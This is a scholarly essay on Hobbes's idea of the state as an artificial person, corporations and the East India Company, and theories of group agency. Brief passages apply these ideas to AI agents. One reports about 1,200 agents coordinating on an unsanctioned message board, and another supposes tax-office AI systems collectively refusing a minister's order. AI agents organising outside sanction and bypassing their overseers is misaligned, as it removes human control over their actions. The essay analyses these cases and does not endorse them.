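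Finally, Hobbes says that bees agree by nature and men only by covenant, which is artificial. Men therefore need a power that keeps them in awe, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words". AI agents fit neither description, because any agreement among them is artificial but comes from training by somebody else, not from a covenant they made. Reliable training would do for them what nature does for bees. If the training is unreliable, threats may not help much. A government can shut an agent down or retrain it, but unless the agent minds, this is closer to repairing a machine than to punishing an official.

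Engineers use the word "reward" for part of this training, but they mean a score that they use to adjust the system's internal settings. Hobbes's rewards work on a person who already wants something. If a state's officials were AI agents, their makers would have shaped them beforehand, and the state would rely much less on reward and punishment, which Hobbes calls its nerves. A state that bought its officials from a company would then depend on that company for some of the concord that Hobbes expected the sovereign to secure.

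Gamburd reaches a different conclusion. He cites a description by OpenAI's chief scientist of AI as "grown more than designed", and argues that a thing people grow is a creature, not an artificial man. But the human members of Hobbes's state also grow, and its founders do not design them. The founders make the state artificial by joining its members together through covenants.

By Gamburd's account, the agents behind OpenAI's claimed proof worked on a single problem for eighty-eight hours, while the company's researchers, as one of them put it, behaved like a bumble bee carrying bits of information between the groups. The agents may have resembled a hive without a sovereign, but they had an arbitrator in Lean, a computer language whose checker either accepts or rejects a formal proof. Hobbes thought geometry unusually peaceful for a similar reason, because he believed nobody is stupid enough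 to persist in a mistake there once someone else has pointed it out. Agents setting a tax rate or choosing a prison site would have no such checker, so somebody would still have to settle their disagreements, although he might not need to frighten them into accepting the decision.

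## Hobbes's state as a person who acts through a representative

The comparison with a watch helps to explain how a state moves, but not how it can sign treaties or borrow money. To explain that, Hobbes took a second comparison from the theatre. In chapter 16 of *Leviathan*, he notes that the Latin word *persona* meant a disguise on the stage, and in particular a mask. The word then passed from the stage to the law courts, where one man speaks for another. A person in this sense is the same as an actor, and to "personate" is to act a part, either one's own or somebody else's.

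Hobbes liked to quote Cicero, who said that in arguing a case he bore three persons: his own, his adversary's and the judge's. One man could bear three persons because "person" here means a role, not a kind of creature. A solicitor buying her lunch is a natural person, because people consider her words and actions her own. When she signs a lease for a client, she is an artificial person, because people consider her words and actions the client's.

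Hobbes's first readers would have found this vocabulary less odd than it sounds today. Skinner (1999), in *Hobbes and the Purely Artificial Person of the State*, illustrates it with *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, where tradesmen rehearse a play about two lovers who whisper through a chink in a wall. They can't bring a wall on stage, so Snout the tinker "presents" Wall. Much of the later argument about Hobbes's state concerns cases like this one, in which the thing represented did not appoint its representative.

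### Authors and actors

Hobbes explains the right a person needs to act for others in business by analogy with property. He calls the person to whom an action belongs its author, just as the person to whom goods belong is their owner. Authority is the right to do an action, and an actor has it when the person whose right it is gives him a commission or licence.

If a farmer sends his steward to sell a horse for at least ten pounds and the steward gets twelve, the farmer must hand over the horse, as if he had made the bargain himself. If the steward accepts five, the farmer owes the buyer nothing, because a covenant binds only its author and he never authorised this one. A buyer who did not ask about the steward's instructions took that risk. If the buyer does ask and the steward cannot show any authority, the buyer may walk away. But if the buyer knew from the start that he would get only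 the steward's word, the steward has made himself the author and must answer for the sale. Hobbes also allows for conditional authors, such as a father who promises to pay his son's debt if the son does not.

One of these rules applies when the steward has already covenanted to obey the farmer, and the farmer orders him to do something against the law of nature, Hobbes's name for the rules of peaceful conduct that reason discovers. Hobbes says that if the steward obeys, the farmer breaks the law of nature and the steward does not. The steward would break it by refusing, because he would be going back on his covenant. Few people would now accept this as an excuse for a serious crime, and a state in which every official relied on it would be dangerous.

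Skinner traces the theory to Roman law, which made the owner of a ship or shop answer for the captain or manager he had appointed. In his two earlier political works, *The Elements of Law* and *De Cive*, Hobbes asked how a crowd's action could be one action, but he did not use the idea of an author. He had no way to tell a genuine representative from an impostor until he introduced authorisation.

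The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought the theory rests on a confusion. When a master orders his servant to give money to a stranger, the master pays but does not act, because the servant acts for him. Skinner replies that Hobbes needs to claim only that the master owns the act. The payment counts as the master's act because he has to take responsibility for it. That seems a good enough answer, but it implies that saying a state "acted" means only that the state must answer for something a human being did.

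### Why a hospital cannot authorise its master

Hobbes says there are few things "incapable of being represented by fiction". A rector can represent a church, a master a hospital and an overseer a bridge, but none of these things can be an author. Giving authority is a voluntary act, and the giver must already hold the right being given. A hospital has no will, so it cannot choose a master, refuse his accounts or dismiss him. Its owners or governors have to authorise him on its behalf, and in Hobbes's view ownership itself depends on a government to enforce it.

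Children and madmen can speak and move, but Hobbes thinks that without the use of reason they cannot be authors of what a guardian does for them. Unlike the hospital, they may acquire reason or recover it. If a guardian leases out a boy's field, the boy can judge the lease reasonable once he has grown up, and so become its author. The judges in the Duchy of Lancaster case did not allow Edward VI's successor this kind of review. An idol can never review what is done in its name, because it does not exist.

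The true God can have representatives too. Hobbes names Moses, who governed the Israelites in God's name, then Christ, and then the Holy Ghost working in the Apostles. Brito Vieira explains in *Making Up and Making Real* that this lets Hobbes reject the idea of the Trinity as three divine beings. For Hobbes, the number of persons depends on the number of representatives, so one God is three persons if three representatives have personated him.

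### How a crowd becomes one person

For Hobbes, a crowd becomes one person when every member individually consents to a common representative. It is one person because of "the unity of the representer, not the unity of the represented".

Suppose two hundred farmers who distrust one another all hire the same man to sell their grain. They need not agree about anything else, or even meet. When he accepts a merchant's price, he makes one sale that binds all two hundred. If half of them had hired a second man who held out for more, the merchant would have faced two sellers, however friendly the farmers were. Each farmer owns only the acts he authorised, so one who told the man to sell only barley has sold no wheat, while one who set no limit owns whatever the man does.

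The covenant that creates the state, in chapter 17, sets no limit on the authority it gives. Hobbes writes that it is as if every man said to every man, "I authorise and give up my right of governing myself" to this man or this assembly. Skinner finds two duties in the formula. Because subjects authorise the sovereign, they must own what he does, and because they give up their right, they must not get in his way. Brito Vieira draws attention to the words "as if". Hobbes is telling subjects what they have committed themselves to if they are to have a state, not reporting a meeting that once took place.

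Hobbes had a political reason for making individuals the parties to this covenant. Writers during the French religious wars had described a covenant between a king and his people, with the people acting as a single body, like a corporation. A people that can make a bargain with its king can also hold him to it. Parliament's supporters in the 1640s accordingly said that a king is greater than any one of his subjects but less than all of them together. Hobbes answered that "all together" can mean two things. If it means the subjects as separate individuals, it means the same as "every one", and the claim contradicts itself. If it means the subjects as one person, the sovereign bears that person, so its power is the same as his.

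This works only if a people has no unity before it has a ruler. A town meeting that votes to set up a council looks like a counterexample. Hobbes could say that the townspeople had already authorised the meeting when they agreed to go along with the majority, so the meeting was their sovereign until it appointed another. That reply is consistent, but it makes it hard to imagine any evidence against him.

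Another weakness of the covenant is that Hobbes wants the subject to give up his right and still answer for how it is used. A farmer who gives up his horse by selling it is not responsible for where the buyer rides it, but he is responsible if he keeps the horse and sends a servant out on it. Critics raise this objection against Skinner in particular, because he treats the covenant as a full transfer of right.

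### A treaty and a dead king

Suppose a king buys a fortress from a neighbouring ruler and promises by treaty to pay ten thousand pounds a year for twenty years. The neighbour hands over the fortress at once, and in the third year the king dies.

The king is the actor, and he negotiates and signs as sovereign. In *On the person and office of the sovereign in Hobbes' Leviathan*, van Apeldoorn explains that Hobbes distinguishes what a sovereign does on his own account, as a natural person, from what he does as the state's representative. If the king had lost the same sum to his neighbour at cards, the debt would presumably have been his own. Hobbes did not think that anyone could separate the two capacities in practice, and van Apeldoorn suggests that Hobbes was answering the parliamentarians who had used the king's office to justify fighting the king.

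When a king signs a treaty with a neighbouring state, his subjects are its authors, and by the rule in chapter 16 of Leviathan it binds them as if they had made it themselves. Skinner adds that the treaty counts as an act of the state, in whose name the king signed it. The treaty does not bind the king personally, because when an actor's authority is evident, the covenant obliges only the author. An ambassador who went beyond his instructions would bind only himself, and the neighbour would have been responsible for checking his credentials. The king could hardly go beyond his instructions, since his subjects gave him none. Hobbes says that they own his acts in matters of common peace and safety, but he leaves the sovereign to judge what those matters are.

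The king's death therefore does not cancel the payments, just as the steward's death would not return the horse to the farmer. Hobbes wrote in chapter 19 that the right of succession gives the state an "artificial eternity". On his theory, the new king takes over the old one's role as the state's representative, and so has to make the payments. If there is no successor and the country falls into civil war, the state is, in Hobbes's phrase, "but a word, without substance", and the neighbour has nobody to collect the payments from.

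Hobbes thought that a covenant with no common power to enforce it, such as a treaty, is void if one side reasonably suspects that the other will not perform. The new king cannot use that excuse, because the neighbour has already performed. His better argument is that by the twentieth year many taxpayers will have been born or grown up since the treaty, and they never authorised the dead king to do anything. If the debt belongs to the individual authors, it ought to shrink as they die. Hobbes could reply that people who accept a state's protection also accept its sovereign and its existing commitments. That may be enough, but it is simpler if the debtor is the state itself, as with the undated bonds that Britain redeemed in 2015.

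### Purely artificial, or a person by fiction?

Hobbes never says which of the cases in chapter 16 the state resembles. Part of the difficulty is that Hobbes calls a person artificial when "he" represents the words and actions of another, and it is not clear whether "he" is the representative or the one represented. The next paragraph suggests that "he" is the representative. That would make the king an artificial person but, oddly, not the state.

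Skinner chose the other reading, relying mainly on *De Homine* (1658), where Hobbes defines a person as someone to whom people attribute words and actions, whether his own or another's. On this definition, the state is an artificial person because people attribute the sovereign's acts to it. The solicitor's client is also an artificial person while the solicitor signs for him, but he can still speak for himself. The state can never speak for itself, so Skinner called it "purely artificial" and grouped it with the hospital and the bridge. He denied that the state was a fictitious person, because when a king imposes a tax, the state really has imposed one, whereas nobody believes that Agamemnon has done anything when an actor plays him.

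In chapter 16, Hobbes says that hospitals and bridges are represented "by fiction", which is awkward for this reading. Skinner thought the phrase misleading and pointed out that Hobbes had dropped it from the Latin *Leviathan* of 1668. Runciman took it at face value in a reply published in 2000. He argued that people attribute an action "truly" when the party represented can authorise and own it, and "by fiction" when that party cannot. The state cannot, so it is a person by fiction, though Runciman added that it is still a person in the real world. Brito Vieira reports that Skinner has since adopted this view. The two were never very far apart, since both held that the sovereign represents a state distinct from himself and from his subjects. They differed mostly over whether "fiction" had to mean make-believe.

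### The critics of fiction

Hobbes's own remark that nobody can represent a bridge until there is a civil government raises an obvious objection. If the state is a person of the same sort as a bridge, it must exist before anyone can represent it, yet it exists only because someone represents it. In 1999 Skinner had tried to answer this with Hobbes's account of motherhood. A mother in the state of nature has dominion over her infant because she brought it into the world, and Skinner suggested that the multitude has a similar dominion over the state. Hobbes does compare the founding covenants with God's words at the creation of man. But he never calls the multitude the state's mother, and unlike an infant with its mother, the state commands the multitude.

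Olsthoorn (2021), in *Leviathan Inc.*, thinks that the state involves no fiction. He shows that Hobbes changed his definition of "person". In the early works a person is either an individual or a corporation, and in *Leviathan* either someone who acts in his own name or a representative. Olsthoorn argues that Hobbes still kept the same idea of the state as an incorporation of natural persons. The state becomes one person because a single sovereign represents each member individually, with that member's authority. This fits the requirement in chapter 16 that every member of the multitude must consent "in particular". It also fits a passage of *The Elements of Law* in which Hobbes says that charters declare corporations to be one person in law, and boasts that no writer on politics had noticed the same of the state. On this reading the sovereign resembles the man who sells grain for two hundred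 farmers, who needs the farmers' authority but does not also need to represent a fictional person.

Other scholars go further and treat the state as closely analogous to a natural person. They start from Hobbes's statement that to personate is to represent "himself or another". Even a natural person, then, wears a mask, and under the covenant each subject lets the sovereign wear his mask. This deals with the problem of the farmer's horse, because the subject keeps his right and the sovereign exercises it for him. It also limits the sovereign, because nobody can own an act that he could not have done in his own name, and people in the state of nature have a right to do only what they might sincerely think helps to preserve them. A ruler who punished innocent people at random would therefore no longer represent his subjects.

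That conclusion is attractive, perhaps a little too attractive to modern readers. Hobbes says that when King David sent Uriah, an innocent man, to his death because he wanted Uriah's wife, he wronged God but did no injury to Uriah, because Uriah had himself given David the right to do as he pleased. A defender of the conclusion can answer that one murder is not a policy of random punishment. Still, Hobbes could easily have said that David had stopped acting in Uriah's name, and he said the opposite.

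Sagar (2018), in *What is the Leviathan?*, proposes that Hobbes is not finally clear about what the Leviathan is, and that this is useful because it points to different ways of conceiving a state. Brito Vieira counts Sagar among the writers who are sceptical even that Hobbes's state is a person. Simendić (2018), in *Persona Civitatis and Thomas Hobbes’s Definition of a Commonwealth*, observes that in *Leviathan* Hobbes compares the commonwealth to an artificial man or an artificial god, but never to an artificial or fictitious person, and adds that the commonwealth also includes its people of flesh and blood. Hobbes's wording is a good reason to be wary of neat classifications, but it does not show that the state is not a person, since he defines the commonwealth as "one person" in chapter 17 and had earlier called a body politic "a fictitious body".

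### What depends on the answer

Brito Vieira defends the fictional reading by explaining what Hobbes meant by fiction. In her account, people who use a fiction treat one thing as if it were another while knowing that it is not, as an audience does when it watches an actor play Coriolanus. A fiction in this sense is neither a lie nor a delusion. People can also make a fiction real by acting on it together. Subjects keep a state in existence when they pay their taxes and obey the courts because they believe that the others will too.

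She relies partly on chapter 42, where Hobbes says that a person in the proper sense is "that which is represented by another". The state can therefore be a person even though it never acts without a sovereign. She replies to the objection about the bridge that the state, unlike corporations, does not depend on civil law. Hobbes builds it from people's natural ability to represent themselves and from the law of nature that tells them to seek peace and keep their covenants. She also cites his description of the sovereign as representative of "all and every one" of the multitude. The sovereign truly represents each of them, because each can authorise him, but represents them as a single body only by fiction, because no such body existed to authorise him.

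This seems the most convincing reading, mainly because it explains why Hobbes wrote both sets of passages. Olsthoorn's evidence concerns the sovereign's relation to each subject, and Runciman's concerns the sovereign's relation to the whole. The difficulty about the bridge does not entirely disappear, since Hobbes made no explicit exception for the state. But the reason he gave, that a bridge's representative gets his authority from its owners or governors, does not seem to apply to the sovereign, who gets his from people who can speak for themselves.

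If Brito Vieira is right, the state is distinct from its ruler but needs one, much as a part in a play is distinct from the actors who take it but needs one of them to speak its lines. One can then say that a king who sells a fortress to pay his gambling debts has betrayed the state, because he holds an office whose purpose is the people's safety. If the state were not a person distinct from the king, he would simply have sold his own fortress. The distinction is more useful for judging a king than for stopping him, because Hobbes gives the subjects no right to remove him in either case.

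The answer also affects what we can learn from the state about mindless things in general. Hobbes makes clear in chapter 16 that a thing without a mind can act through others. Olsthoorn's reading implies that the state is not an example, because everyone the sovereign represents has a mind, while on Brito Vieira's reading it is the most powerful example. Even so, a mindless thing needs people with minds in order to act. The bridge needs an owner who can decide to appoint an overseer and an overseer who can understand what he has to do, and Hobbes's state needs subjects and a sovereign for the same reasons.

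## Corporations as smaller commonwealths inside the state

Hobbes's state contains many other groups that act through a representative, such as towns, universities and trading companies. In chapter 22 of *Leviathan*, *Of Systems Subject, Political, and Private*, he calls any number of men joined in one interest or business a "system". He compares the lawful ones to the muscles of a body and the unlawful ones to boils.

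A system is regular if one man or assembly represents all its members, and irregular if nobody does. The state is the only regular system that answers to no one but its own representative, and all the others are subordinate to a sovereign. Hobbes calls these subordinate systems political if the sovereign created them, for example by granting a charter to a town or university. He calls them private if subjects set them up among themselves, or if a foreign power authorised them. A family under its father is private and lawful. A gang of thieves with a leader is private and unlawful, and so is a group authorised by a foreign power to spread doctrines and build a party against the government. Hobbes probably had Catholic missionaries in mind.

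A market crowd is an irregular system, and it is lawful because its purpose is harmless and obvious. A crowd is unlawful if its purpose is bad, or if it is large and nobody knows its purpose. Hobbes says a thousand men may lawfully sign a petition, but if all thousand come to deliver it they are a tumult, since one or two would have been enough. He sets no fixed limit, but considers a crowd too big when the officers present could not suppress it and bring it to justice.

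The sovereign's letters and the ordinary law always limit the power of a political body's representative. If a town council votes seven to five to do something its charter forbids, Hobbes counts this as the act of the council and of the seven, but not of the five. The sovereign can punish the council by dissolving it, which for such a body is the death penalty. Innocent IV had wanted to protect the canon who voted against a fraud, and Hobbes advises such dissenters to have their protest put on record. A member with a grievance against the body takes it to the sovereign's judges, because the whole body is only his "fellow-subject".

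### Merchants and monopolies

Hobbes argues that merchants who could trade on their own form a corporation because its charter gives them a "double monopoly". A partnership would be enough if they only needed to share the cost of a ship. If one company has the sole right to trade with a country, English weavers can sell their cloth for that market only to the company, and foreign customers can buy it only from the company. The company therefore pays the weavers less and charges the foreigners more. It also pays foreigners less for the goods it brings home and charges English buyers more for them. Hobbes thought such companies would be very profitable for a commonwealth if their members acted as one body abroad and competed with one another at home.

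Hobbes knew these companies first-hand. On 19 June 1622 his patron and former pupil, William Cavendish, transferred to him a share in the Virginia Company, which governed the English colony there. Hobbes remained a member until the Crown forced the company into liquidation in 1624. According to Jessen, in *The State of the Company*, he was also active in its sister company, which had settled Bermuda. Cavendish was then governor of that company, and Hobbes probably did more for it than earlier scholars thought, according to Bauer (2024) in *Hobbes, Cavendish, and the Bermuda Company*. The attendance lists name Hobbes 37 times, but they usually end with "divers others", so he may have been at more meetings. In March 1623 the Bermuda Company asked him and its deputy governor to investigate a shareholder who had let his planter sell tobacco to any buyer. The company controlled such sales to recover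 the money it advanced to planters, so the case threatened its income.

Despite his experience, Hobbes was not an entirely reliable witness. He writes that the London assemblies never entrusted a colony to a local assembly and instead sent out a single governor. But an elected assembly had met at Jamestown in 1619, though the governor could veto its decisions.

Historians disagree about which kind of company Hobbes was describing in chapter 22 of *Leviathan*. In a regulated company, each merchant traded with his own money under common rules. A joint-stock company pooled its members' money and traded as one. Bauer thinks the chapter is about regulated companies. Mansell (2024), in *Who speaks for the corporation?*, thinks it is about joint-stock companies, which most resemble modern business corporations. Hobbes says the merchants have no common stock except what they contribute for ships,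 crews and supplies, which seems to fit Bauer's reading better. Bauer also warns against treating Hobbes as an enemy of all monopolies. In *Behemoth*, his history of the civil war, Hobbes blamed Parliament for abolishing them and leaving the kingdom "without money".

### Worms in the entrails

In chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, "Of Those Things that Weaken, or Tend to the Dissolution of a Common-wealth", Hobbes lists the diseases of states. One is the great number of corporations, which he calls "many lesser commonwealths in the bowels of a greater" and compares to worms in a man's entrails. He gives no argument for this, and places it among the less serious diseases, in the same sentence as a town large enough to raise and pay for an army.

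Hobbes's comparison of corporations to worms can draw on several claims about them. They hold money and men that the state might need. Elsewhere in the chapter Hobbes compares monopolies, which gather a country's treasure into a few private hands, to the blood that collects in the chest in pleurisy. Corporations may also compete for their members' loyalty. Hobbes worried most about churches, because a subject whose bishop forbids what his king commands has two masters. Carl Schmitt later counted churches among the "indirect powers". Like the state, a corporation has a representative who decides for many people, and Runciman treats both as machines of the same kind. The sovereign also licensed many corporations, so he is partly to blame for them.

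The corporate form can't be dangerous by itself, because a college of twelve fellows has a representative and no king need fear it. But the form does make resources more dangerous. Ten thousand rich men who cannot agree on anything are no rival to a government, but they might become one if they had a council and a treasurer. The sovereign's power to revoke a licence, which the Crown used against the Virginia Company, limits this danger only while he is stronger than the body he licensed. Hobbes applied much the same test to crowds when he asked whether the officers could suppress them. Most of the danger therefore seems to come from resources, above all armed men, in the hands of a body organised enough to use them. Loyalty matters because it decides whether the men would follow the corporation against the state.

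The image of worms suggests a different worry. Hobbes objects to the number of corporations and says nothing here about their size. Worms are small and live off a man without taking his place. A single corporation strong enough to fight the state is more like the oversized town.

### The East India Company

The East India Company began as an ordinary trading company, chartered by Elizabeth I on 31 December 1600. In 1668 Charles II leased it Bombay for ten pounds a year, and by the end of the century its charters allowed it to coin money, hold courts and make war on non-Christian rulers. Its troops defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey in 1757. In 1765 the Mughal emperor, the nominal overlord of much of India, made it his tax collector for Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. Writers most often put its army at about 260,000 men in 1803, roughly twice the size of the British army, though some estimates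 are lower. By the 1850s it governed more than half of the Indian subcontinent directly and supervised the princes who ruled most of the rest.

Philip Stern argues in *The Company-State* (2011) that the East India Company was a government long before the Battle of Plassey, after which it is often said to have stumbled into an empire. In the seventeenth century it was already taxing, judging and defending the people of its settlements. It drew some of its authority from English charters and some from grants by Asian rulers, so it was not simply an arm of the English state. If Stern is right, Hobbes's phrase "lesser commonwealth" describes the Company almost literally.

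Stern's account also shows where Hobbes's categories fit poorly. In England the Company was a political body because the Crown had created it. In Bengal its English charter was only "authority from a stranger", and its public standing came from the emperor. It was therefore subordinate to two sovereigns at once, and one was much more successful than the other at controlling it.

Parliament took control of the East India Company gradually. In 1773 the Company needed a loan of £1.4 million to avoid bankruptcy, and Parliament began to regulate its rule in India. In 1784 a board of ministers took over supervision of the Company's policy. Parliament ended most of the Company's monopoly in 1813 and stopped it trading from 1833. In 1857 much of the Company's Bengal army rebelled, and the next year Parliament transferred the Company's territories and troops to the Crown.

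The emperor never regained control. The Company had agreed to pay him 2.6 million rupees a year from Bengal's taxes, but it stopped within a decade, and he had no army that could make it pay. Parliament could enforce its terms because the directors lived within reach of its courts and the Company needed the state's money and navy. The Company had the same form in London and Bengal and held a licence from both rulers, so neither explains the difference. The rebellion of 1857 suggests that loyalty mattered as well, since the Company's large army became a danger to it once the soldiers stopped obeying.

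The Company's influence in Parliament more closely fits Hobbes's comparison of corporations to worms inside a body. Hobbes thought that a man whose private interest was being decided by a sovereign assembly could justly win over as many members as he could, and even pay them, unless a law forbade it. But if members met privately to steer the rest, he called it a conspiracy. Many members of Parliament owned Company stock, which put them somewhere between these two cases.

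### Whose creature is a corporation?

In the argument that Mansell discusses, the political theorist David Ciepley defends a version of the concession theory, in which government creates the business corporation, so it is not a purely private body. Two people who open a shop together own its stock and are liable for its debts. Ciepley thinks they cannot separate the shop's property and debts from their own by contract, because that breaks the normal market rules of property and liability, so the state has to grant the separation. In his view, the directors' authority over staff and property therefore comes from the state, even though the shareholders elect them.

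This is a good reason to think that a state is entitled to rewrite the terms on which corporations exist. It is a weaker reason to think that the state will be able to, since the Mughal emperor was also the source of the Company's authority in Bengal, yet could not control it.

Mansell accepts that a corporation is a person distinct from its shareholders, but denies that its interests must therefore be distinct from theirs. On his Hobbesian theory, shareholders form a corporation much as subjects form a state. They authorise a common representative, the shareholders' meeting, which elects directors, and what it does in the corporation's name counts as their own act. The charter limits the representative's power but is not the source of that power, just as a licensing law limits what a publican may sell without making the state the seller.

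Chapter 22 supports both sides in part. Hobbes says that whatever a representative does within the sovereign's letters is the sovereign's act, and that "every one" is therefore its author. Scholars who trace corporate authority to the state rely on this passage. Mansell replies that in the Latin edition Hobbes limits "every one" to those who compose the body. The rules on debt also support Mansell, because Hobbes makes each member of a merchant company liable to outsiders for everything the company owes.

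Modern shareholders do not usually have that liability, and many never vote. Mansell deals with this by separating ownership of an act from blame for it. BP paid an estimated $61.6 billion between 2010 and 2016 for the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Shareholders bore this cost through their equity, whether or not they had held shares at the time, but they were not culpable. The theory works better for the East India Company, whose shareholders met and argued about policy. In 1767 they voted for a higher dividend against the directors' wishes. Parliament then capped the dividend, so it would be odd to call the state the author of their decision.

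### A company that supplies the state's AI

Hobbes defined a system as a number of men, but his questions about who speaks for a group and who allowed it also apply to groups of AI agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026), a report for the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. Hobbes might have called the group an unlawful irregular system, since nobody had permitted it or appointed a representative. But one agent gave tasks to many of the others, and if it counts as their representative, the group was more like the gang of thieves.

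A company that sells AI systems to a government is easier to classify, at least in law. It is a regular, lawful and subordinate body because the law created it, its directors speak for it and the courts can hear complaints against it. But a company can be subordinate in law and still exercise powers of government, as the East India Company did after it gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765.

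Most suppliers, such as a firm that sells desks to the tax office, never become rivals to the state. But a firm that supplies the AI systems that assess tax may have some say over tax, because it trained them and may be able to change them remotely. Suppose a minister orders these systems to find out which of his critics have made mistakes in their returns, and the firm's rules forbid it. If one human clerk refuses, the minister can give the job to another. If the systems refuse, they may all refuse at once, and he has to negotiate with the firm. Many people would be glad of that, but Hobbes would say that the tax office now has two masters, and that the firm could block good orders as well as bad ones.

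Such a firm has no army, and its country's government can tax it, inspect it or take it over, so whether it is a rival depends largely on whether the state could manage without it. The firm remains subordinate to a government that can change suppliers, run the systems on its own computers and keep enough staff who know the work. A government that has let those staff go is closer to the position of the emperor, who had appointed a tax collector he could not dismiss. A state that buys from a foreign firm is weaker still, because the firm's government could order it to withdraw the systems, and the buyer's courts could do little about it.

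## Whether states are persons or agents in their own right

Hobbes held that a council speaks with the voice of its majority. That works well enough when the council votes on a single question. But many groups have to give reasons for their decisions, so they vote on several connected questions, and the majority's answers can contradict one another. Modern theories of group agency start from this problem and hold that an organised group can judge and act in its own right.

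### Three judges and a contract

Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages. By law, he does if and only if there was a valid contract and he breached it. The judges vote as follows.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second judge | Yes | No | No |
| Third judge | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly from her own views. Yet majorities hold that there was a contract, that the defendant breached it, and that he is not liable. The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager (2004) call this the doctrinal paradox. The defendant wins if the court counts votes only on liability, but loses if it counts votes on contract and breach and infers liability from the results.

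Pettit (2003) explains in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* that the problem arises when a different majority supports each premise but only a minority supports them all. Here only the first judge supports both. If a share *m* of the group supports each of two premises, at least 2*m* − 1 must support both, so the problem is ruled out when *m* is more than three quarters. With three premises, each needs the support of more than five sixths.

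Pettit also describes three workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree that they should give it up if the danger is serious, the measure would work and they can bear the loss. Each worker rejects a different one of these premises, so two of the three accept each premise, but all three vote against the sacrifice. If the group reasons from the premises that most of its members accept, it will adopt a plan that none of them supports.

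The group could insist on unanimity, but it would often fail to decide anything, as Hobbes had said of bodies in which every member holds a veto. Other voting procedures have problems too. In 2002 Pettit and the philosopher Christian List published a proof that no voting procedure can do all of the following: accept any consistent set of opinions from the members, give the members equal weight, treat every question by the same rule, and always produce a complete and consistent set of group opinions. To be consistent, a group must therefore be ready to overrule its members on something. The court could find the defendant liable, or it could keep its verdict and declare, against the majority, that there was no breach.

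Pettit calls this "collectivizing reason". States usually face the choice over time. Suppose a legislature votes in March to freeze taxes and in June to stop borrowing, with a different majority each time, and in October most members want to spend more on the navy. Unless they let the earlier votes decide the matter, the state ends up with policies it cannot carry out together. Pettit thinks that a group whose earlier judgements govern its later ones is a subject in its own right, because nobody can simply infer its views from those of its members. He adds that this requires no collective consciousness.

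The example proves that a group's judgements can differ from its members', but not quite that the group does the judging, because members can manipulate the procedure. The second judge thinks that there was a contract but no breach. If she knows that the court will reason from the premises, she can also vote that there was no contract, and the defendant wins. Anyone who looked only at the court's reasoning would miss why it found no contract. This complicates Pettit's case but does not refute it, because the finding binds the court afterwards, whatever the judge's motive.

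*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* proposes an empirical test of group agency, using the United States Supreme Court. The paper compares the weight later cases give to reasons most of the justices shared with the weight they give to premises only a minority supported. Equal weight would be evidence that the Court has a mind of its own, though rather indirect evidence, because it concerns how later judges treat the Court.

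### Wendt's three tests

Pettit requires only that a group reason consistently. Alexander Wendt, a scholar of international relations, asked whether a state could be a person in a fuller sense. He had written in *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999) that "states are people too", and *The state as person in international theory* (Wendt 2004) examines how far this is literally true.

Most of Wendt's colleagues wrote about what states want and believe but, if pressed, said that states were only "as if" persons, a shorthand for what individuals do. Wendt replied that it would be a miracle for theories that treat states as persons to work so well if state persons were not real. But a phrase can support accurate predictions without being literally true. People predict the dawn accurately by saying that the sun rises, although the phrase really describes the turning of the earth. Wendt's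 colleagues can likewise say that the theories succeed because "the state" really describes many individuals.

Wendt's other arguments are better. He sets aside legal and moral personhood, which he thinks depend entirely on social recognition. Medieval courts put animals on trial, so the animals were legal persons, although they could not understand the proceedings. He asks instead whether a state has the internal properties that make something a person, and he proposes three tests.

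The first test is intentional agency. An intentional agent keeps one identity over time, has beliefs and ordered desires, and chooses rationally between the options open to it. The philosopher Michael Bratman held that a group's intention is just its members' matching intentions and their knowledge that they share them. Wendt objects that members often go along with a policy they do not intend, for instance to avoid conflict, and that a state's intention can outlast everyone who held it. Wendt adds that no single person can intend to wage a war, because nobody can intend what he cannot control. He concludes that a state's intentions depend on its members' intentions but not on any particular members. He calls this relation supervenience, a term from the philosophy of mind, where it describes how the same thought might rest on different brain states.

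He adds that no one person knows everything an army needs to know, yet states know how to fight. Edwin Hutchins had made a similar point in a study of navigation aboard a US Navy ship, where the crew and their instruments together worked out what no sailor worked out alone. States seem to pass this test when they are well organised, but much less clearly when their ministries pursue contradictory policies.

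The second test is whether the state is an organism. Biologists disagree about how to define one, so Wendt uses five common features: being an individual, having parts and a whole that depend on each other, resisting decay, responding to the outside world in its own way, and reproducing genetically. States resist decay, sometimes for centuries, and they decide for themselves which foreign events matter. But they do not reproduce genetically, and their citizens can outlive them, whereas a rat's leg dies when it is cut off. Wendt therefore calls the state a superorganism, a group of separate creatures that together work like one organism. His standard examples are bee and ant colonies. Hobbes had used bees and ants to show how human beings differ from creatures that need no government.

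Wendt suggests that natural selection works on states as well as on individuals, because young men and women die in wars for the sake of the group at the age when they would otherwise have children. He admits that biologists dispute whether selection works on groups. Conscription would also explain many of the deaths without group selection.

The third test is consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be the thing. Wendt discusses Todd Hall's attempt to explain how a state can be angry. According to Hall, a state's story about itself makes the anger possible, but individuals do the feeling. Wendt concludes that states fail the test if everything that exists is ultimately physical. He is reluctant to settle on this conclusion because scientists cannot yet explain human consciousness in physical terms either, and because he fears that a state without consciousness would be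 only an "impoverished and truncated" kind of person.

### The replies to Wendt

Three critics answered Wendt in the same issue of the journal. Colin Wight, by Wendt's account, agreed that a state cannot be reduced to its members but thought its intentions could be reduced to theirs. If Wight is right, the intention to invade a country belongs to the people who planned the invasion, even though the state as a whole carried it out.

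Patrick Jackson reversed the slogan in the title of his article, *Hegel's House, or "People are States Too"*. He argued that social practices make persons, including human beings, and that we should not look for an inner essence in either states or humans. Wendt replied that this would make the animals tried in medieval courts persons in every sense. Jackson's view still fits states better than it fits animals, because a state, unlike an animal, would not exist if people stopped treating it as one.

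Neumann (2004), in *Beware of organicism*, objected to comparing states to living things. Wendt reports that Neumann called him a "dated Durkheimian", after the sociologist Émile Durkheim, and thought that anyone who pictures the state as an organism will focus on the state itself and neglect the relations that produce it.

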